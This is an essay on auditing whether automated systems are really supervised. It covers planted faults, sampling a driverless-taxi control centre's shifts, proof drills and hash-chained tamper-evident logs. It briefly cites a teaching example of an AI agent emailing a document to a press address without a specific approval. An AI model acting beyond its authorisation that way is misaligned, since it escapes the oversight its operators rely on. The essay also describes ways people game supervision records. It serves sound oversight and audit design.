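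Finally, a planted fault might cause harm if nobody removes it. In an X-ray test the weapon exists only on the screen, so the main risk is that a screener who has just found it overlooks a real weapon in the same bag. The second inspection guards against this. Screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may also assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it planted nothing, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

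A planted fault could do more damage at the lender, because an approved recommendation pays out money. The tester could use copies of old applications under invented names, so that no real applicant is left waiting, and have the software block any payment on them. The tester could also keep a list of the planted cases, hidden from reviewers, and check each evening that every case has been withdrawn.

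### Planted errors in AI output

The EDPS describes similar experiments with radiologists and clinicians, in which the researchers knew which of the AI's suggestions were wrong. A test inside the normal workflow would also capture the effects of backlogs, targets and boredom.

Such a test is good evidence that a reviewer read the documents only if the fault can't be found without reading them. Suppose the lender's software recommends approving a loan, and the tester has altered the payslips to show half the income stated on the application. Someone who reads only the summary screen will approve it. A reviewer who rejects it and cites the low income has almost certainly read the payslips, which is better evidence than a log of opened documents. If the tester instead plants an applicant aged 210, a reviewer could catch the fault at a glance. An employer could get an excellent score by planting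 only faults of that kind, so an inspector needs to see the faults as well as the score.

Planted tests might also have settled part of the dispute over Cigna's doctors. A tester could have added ten claims to a doctor's queue that failed the software's check but whose medical files plainly justified the procedure. A doctor who caught 80% of wrong denials would have had about a one in ten million chance of denying all ten. A doctor who never opened the files could not have identified the planted claims.

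AI output is harder to test than baggage in one respect. Airports know roughly what a gun looks like in an X-ray image, whereas a new version of the lender's software may make mistakes that nobody has seen before. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice on old types of fault would do little to help reviewers find a new one. The lender could have a second person re-examine a random sample of the current version's decisions, plant the errors that person finds, and add new ones after every update. The reviewers' scores might drop each time, but the lower scores would be more useful to the lender than a steady 95% on faults that the software no longer makes.

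## How an audit could establish that an automated system was supervised

A planted test can show that a supervisor catches faults, but it reveals little about the hours when nobody is testing. To cover those hours, an audit needs other evidence as well. Suppose a company runs 400 driverless taxis around the clock from a control centre with 20 desks. Each desk is responsible for 20 taxis, and each day has three eight-hour shifts, so the number of shifts due in a year is

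20 × 3 × 365 = 21,900.

The law requires the company to supervise every taxi in service. The company has appointed a head of supervision and written a procedure, and the person at each desk signs a report after every shift. An outside auditor has to find out how many of those shifts were really supervised.

### Defining supervision

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an AI agent until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our taxis are supervised" specifies none of these. The company and the auditor should settle all four before anyone reads the records, so that neither can adjust the definition to suit the result.

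The company might define a supervised shift as one in which a trained supervisor stays at the desk, opens each taxi's live video at least once every ten minutes, and answers each taxi's alerts within 15 seconds, looking at its video before answering. The shift counts as unsupervised if the desk is empty for longer than five minutes at a time, or if the supervisor misses more than 10% of the video checks or alerts.

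The auditor should first confirm that a person could complete the required checks in the time available. Twenty taxis need 960 video checks in eight hours. At five seconds each, the checks take 80 minutes, which leaves plenty of time for alerts. If they took nine hours, supervisors would have to skip checks or falsify their reports, and the audit would be measuring a bad procedure.

Under Zhao's rule, one proven violation contradicts a claim about every action. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every action and that each action complied. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable. A random sample therefore cannot prove "we supervised every shift", although it can disprove it. An auditor who relies on a sample needs a claim that the sample can support, such as "fewer than 2% of shifts were unsupervised".

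### Listing every shift that was due

The auditor cannot draw a fair sample from the signed reports, because a shift that nobody worked may have no report. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, likewise says that an auditor of company accounts cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can sample shipping documents instead.

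The equivalent here is the taxis' own trip data, which show how many taxis were on the road at any time and so how many desks the company should have staffed. Suppose the trip data imply 21,900 shifts but the company has only 21,500 reports. The other 400 shifts, 1.8% of the total, have no report. If nobody worked them, an auditor who sampled only the reports might find no problem.

The list is useful only if each shift left evidence that the auditor can examine. According to the PCAOB, sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence. The company must therefore have logins, video requests and responses being recorded before the year begins. An auditor who arrives in December and finds only signatures can watch some shifts in person, but cannot establish what happened in the previous eleven months.

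### Drawing the sample

If 2% of shifts were unsupervised, the chance that 149 randomly chosen shifts include none of them is

(1 − 0.02)^149 ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%.

The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor finds none, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2%. They cannot say the rate is zero, because 2% of 21,900 shifts is 438, and a sample of 149 could miss a slightly smaller number.

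In general, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsupervised shift when their true share is p, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1% this gives 299 shifts, and for 0.1% it gives 2,995. The "rule of three" gives a quick approximation. When nobody has observed an event in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 149 shifts, that is 2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication.

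Many audits accept a looser limit. Guidance from HUD, the US housing department, suggests checking at least 65 items for an important requirement when the auditor tolerates exceptions in 5% of cases. If the auditor checked 65 shifts here, a control centre with 1,000 unsupervised shifts a year would pass about one time in 20.

If the sample includes an unsupervised shift, the auditor can no longer claim a rate below 2%. For a sample of 150, McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an accountants' guide, gives upper limits of 2.0% with no failures, 3.2% with one and 4.2% with two. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 2% must plan for 236 shifts from the start. Adding shifts after a failure until the figure looks acceptable would give the company extra chances to pass.

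The auditor must also decide how to treat missing records. Zhao would call a shift without them undecidable. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider why they cannot test an item and ordinarily to count it as a failure. The PCAOB's approach is better for this audit, because otherwise the company could improve its result by losing the records of its worst shifts.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every unsupervised shift in the sample. If they recognise only 80% of them, a true rate of 2% looks like 1.6%, and the auditor needs 186 shifts. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* notes that auditors often enlarge a sample to allow for such errors, but that clients often accept the risk to save money.

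The auditor has to select shifts from the whole year. If all 149 came from one week in June, the company could pass by staffing that week well. The result also applies only to the year as a whole. About 50 of the 149 shifts will be night shifts, so even if all 50 were supervised, the auditor could say only that less than about 6% of night shifts were unsupervised. To claim less than 2% for nights alone, the auditor would need a sample of 149 night shifts.

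### Comparing with independent records

For each sampled shift, the auditor compares the signed report with records that the supervisor did not write. Suppose one of the 149 is a night shift at desk 7, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The supervisor reported staying at the desk throughout and answering all 41 alerts on time. The door data show the supervisor's card leaving the control room at 2:10 and returning at 2:52. During those 42 minutes, three taxis sent alerts and each received an answer from desk 7 within two seconds, but the video server has no request from that desk.

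Perhaps a colleague pressed the button, or the supervisor had written a small program to do it. Either way, nobody looked at the video before answering, and unless the auditor finds evidence of a replacement, the desk had no supervisor for 42 minutes. The shift counts as unsupervised, although it would have looked excellent in a report that covered only response times.

The auditor should compare the centre's log with the taxis' logs in both directions. Checking that each answer in the centre's log reached a taxi exposes invented answers, and checking that each alert in the taxis' logs appears in the centre's log exposes omitted alerts. Neither check will find an event that both logs omitted.

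The auditor also has to check who could have influenced each record. The taxis' logs are independent of the supervisors, but the company could alter them. Door data from the building's landlord or connection data from the mobile network would be harder for the company to change.

An approval also needs to be specific. In an example that Zhao invented for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address, and its log shows that a user confirmed something in the chat window. But the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and document, so the email breaks the firm's policy. Similarly, the control centre's approval to cross a solid line should name the taxi, the place and the manoeuvre. Otherwise the company could use one approval to justify several manoeuvres.

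### Planted tests and published counts

To test whether supervisors can catch a fault and act on it, a tester adds an imaginary taxi to a supervisor's list and plays a recorded scene, such as a taxi about to pass a stopped school bus. As in airport screening, the tester needs varied faults and some harmless scenes. Some dangerous scenes should come with an alert and others without one, because a supervisor who looks only after an alert would pass every test that began with one.

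The tests without alerts might expose a weakness in the company's own procedure. A supervisor who follows it opens each taxi's video for five seconds in every 600. If a hazard lasts 20 seconds and occurs at a random moment, the chance that the supervisor sees any of it is

(20 + 5) ÷ 600 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Even a perfect supervisor would therefore miss about 96% of the brief hazards that the taxi fails to detect. More training would not help, so the company would need to give each supervisor fewer taxis and require more frequent checks, or stop claiming that its supervisors protect against such hazards.

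The audit should test whether a supervisor can stop the system as well as see the fault. On a closed track, the tester should have a supervisor stop a real taxi and measure how long the command takes to work. Knight Capital's staff were looking at the problem but had no good way to stop it.

Finally, the auditor publishes the counts, including the number of checks that found nothing, which Uber never recorded. The result might look like this:

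| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Shifts due | 21,900 |
| Shifts chosen at random | 149 |
| Found unsupervised | 1 |
| Records missing, counted as unsupervised | 1 |
| Planted hazards with an alert | 200, of which supervisors caught 168 |
| Planted hazards without an alert | 100, of which supervisors caught 5 |
| Harmless planted scenes | 200, of which supervisors stopped the taxi in 6 |

The best estimate is that 1.3% of shifts (2 ÷ 149) were unsupervised, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate was below about 4.2%. The company has therefore not shown that the rate was below 2%, though it may have been. Supervisors handled most alerts well and rarely stopped a taxi without reason, but they provided almost no protection against brief hazards that came without an alert.

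### Proof drills

Regulators who want a quicker check than a year-long audit could use a recurring exercise in which an organisation reconstructs one real, recent case from its records within a set time. Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes this in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. He suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work and setting the limit according to the risk.

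The organisation has to produce a small file that an outsider can follow from start to finish. Suppose the regulator asks why taxi 212 crossed a solid line at 5:42 p.m. on 9 June. The file would need to show the taxi's request, the supervisor's answer and what the taxi then did, with the time of each. It would list the software version and settings in use that day, and who had approved any important changes to them. It would trace the information behind the decision, such as the video the supervisor saw, to its source. It would name the person responsible for the review, and record the checks made and what the company changed afterwards.

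A drill is a good test of whether records exist, fit together and can be found by the people who need them. A company with an excellent policy might still discover that its video server deletes footage after 48 hours, or that nobody can match a supervisor's login to a taxi's request. Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a weakness to fix and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing.

Passing one drill is weak evidence of how often supervision happens. A company that could reconstruct 90% of its cases would pass a single drill 90% of the time and 12 monthly drills in a row only about 28% of the time, so repeated drills are more informative. But drills test the company's ability to explain what happened, not its ability to supervise, and even a perfect file may come from a case in which the supervisor pressed "approve" after a glance.

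The regulator should choose the cases, because a company would naturally choose well-documented ones. Some cases should be uneventful. Bouzoukas's drill begins with an outcome that AI influenced, but a regulator could also ask who was supervising taxi 212 at 3:15 a.m. on a night when it needed no help. Because 72 hours is long enough for someone to write a missing note and backdate it, the regulator also needs a way to tell whether the records have changed.

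### Tamper-evident logs

Software can make such changes detectable with a hash, a short code that it calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry depends on both that entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1),

where H is the hash function.

Suppose entry 5,000 records that a supervisor failed to answer an alert, and a manager later changes it to "answered in 9 seconds". The hash of entry 5,000 changes, which changes the hash of entry 5,001, and so on to the end of the log. If the regulator received the hash of entry 6,000 that night, it can recalculate that hash from the altered log and find that it doesn't match the one it received.

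The regulator's copy is essential. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-assisted genome design, explains that someone who controls both the log and the means of checking it can rewrite the entries from any point and recalculate every later hash. They can also delete the end of the log, because a shortened chain is still valid. An outside party therefore needs to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. If the control centre sends these every hour, the company has at most an hour to rewrite an entry without detection.

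Checking a long chain can be slow, but the computation needed is no great obstacle if the hashes are arranged in a tree, as Crosby and Wallach (2009) did in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Each hash in the tree summarises the two below it, and the one at the top summarises the whole log. To check one event, an auditor needs only the hashes along its path to the top. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype could prove that an event was present with 3 kilobytes of data, while an ordinary hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

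Crosby and Wallach's design also guards against a company that shows different versions of its log to different people. The company must publish a signed summary as it adds events, and be able to prove that each new summary is consistent with the earlier ones. But they point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

None of this shows that an entry was true when someone made it. If a supervisor records a video check that never took place, or a nuclear operator writes "satisfactory" for a room he did not enter, the chain will preserve the false entry. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes such a log for AI-assisted work, acknowledges that its method relies on honest recording and protects the record only afterwards.

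The auditor also cannot use the chain to detect an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The auditor still needs door data and the taxis' logs to find false and missing entries. Hash-chaining those records too would make it harder for the company to alter them before the auditor arrives.

### Comparing the methods

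If comparing the records takes half an hour per shift, a sample of 149 shifts takes about 75 hours. The other estimates of effort in this table are rough judgements.

| Method | What it supports | Cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letters and signed reports | The company appointed a supervisor | Very low | Sign without looking |
| Random sample compared with independent records | A supervisor was present and opened the video | About 75 hours, plus data storage | Open each video for a moment, or leave some shifts off the list |
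| Planted tests | The supervisor looked, and could catch and act on faults like those planted | Moderate, mostly for making realistic scenes | Plant easy faults or warn the staff |
| Proof drill | The company can show who was responsible and what they did in one case | Up to a few days of staff time | Choose an easy case or fill gaps before the deadline |
| Tamper-evident log | None of the four claims by itself, but it protects the evidence for them | Low, but an outsider must hold the hashes | Enter false information or log nothing |

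None of these methods shows that supervision reduced harm. To test whether it did, the company could randomly assign some desks 10 taxis instead of 20 and compare how often the taxis had near-misses. This would show the effect of closer supervision, but not the effect of having supervision rather than none.

### Surveillance and targets

The audit depends on detailed records of when supervisors left the room and how quickly they answered each alert, and supervisors may reasonably object to this monitoring. The EU's GDPR requires employers to limit the personal data they process to what they need for a stated purpose. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in introducing technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights said that courts should consider whether an employer gave advance notice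 of monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

Keeping fewer records can meet much of this objection. The auditor could draw 12 or 13 shifts at the end of each month, and the company would then delete the detailed records of the other 1,800 or so, except where there was an accident or another law required it to keep them. Crosby and Wallach's design lets a company delete old events from a log under an agreed rule and still prove that nothing else disappeared. Bouzoukas suggests controlling access to sensitive material and redacting it, provided that a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence.

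The results also don't need to identify individuals. A centre with 21,900 shifts a year might employ about 100 supervisors, so the sample would include only one or two shifts from each. That is far too few to judge anyone's performance, so the company would lose little by agreeing not to use the audit for pay or ranking. The company would find it harder to promise that nobody will be disciplined when the auditor finds a desk empty for 42 minutes.

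Cameras that track supervisors' eyes would give better evidence of attention, but they would record every glance for eight hours. The company should first try planted tests, which are less intrusive because they record only how a supervisor responded to particular scenes.

Another objection is that people work towards whatever the auditor counts. If the company rewards supervisors for completing 960 video checks, they can open each video for one second and finish in 16 minutes. If it rewards fast answers, they may answer before they understand the scene. The auditor can look for this by comparing the measures. If the number of checks rises while supervisors catch fewer planted hazards, they are probably clicking through the videos. Planted tests can also skew attention, as they may at airports, so the tester should change the scenes often.

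### Auditors' fees and small operators

If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to overlook an absent supervisor. Crosby and Wallach's system depends on at least one auditor being incorruptible, which software cannot guarantee.

Changing how auditors are hired can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once,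 and pollution is easier to measure again than supervision, but the same arrangements would suit the control centre.

A regulator could assign the auditor, pay a fixed fee from a levy on all operators, and have a second auditor recheck 15 of the 149 shifts. If the first auditor had wrongly passed ten shifts, the recheck would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of them. The risk of losing future work might then outweigh any benefit the first auditor would get from pleasing the company.

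The cost objection is strongest for small operators. Suppose a company has one desk and 400 shifts a year, of which eight, or 2%, were unsupervised. The formula for a large population slightly overstates the sample required, because each shift the auditor examines noticeably reduces the number left. The more exact method, which PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* applies to contaminated surfaces, gives 124 shifts instead of 149. The auditor must therefore examine almost a third of the small operator's shifts, compared with less than 1% of the large operator's.

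A regulator could let small operators show a rate below 5% instead, which would require a sample of 55 shifts, or let them combine results from several years. It could also provide software that compares door and login data for every shift, so the auditor would examine only the discrepancies. Ten small operators could share one auditor, but 149 shifts drawn from all ten would support a claim only about the group. If the operators were the same size, one that left a fifth of its shifts unsupervised would raise the group's rate by just two percentage points.
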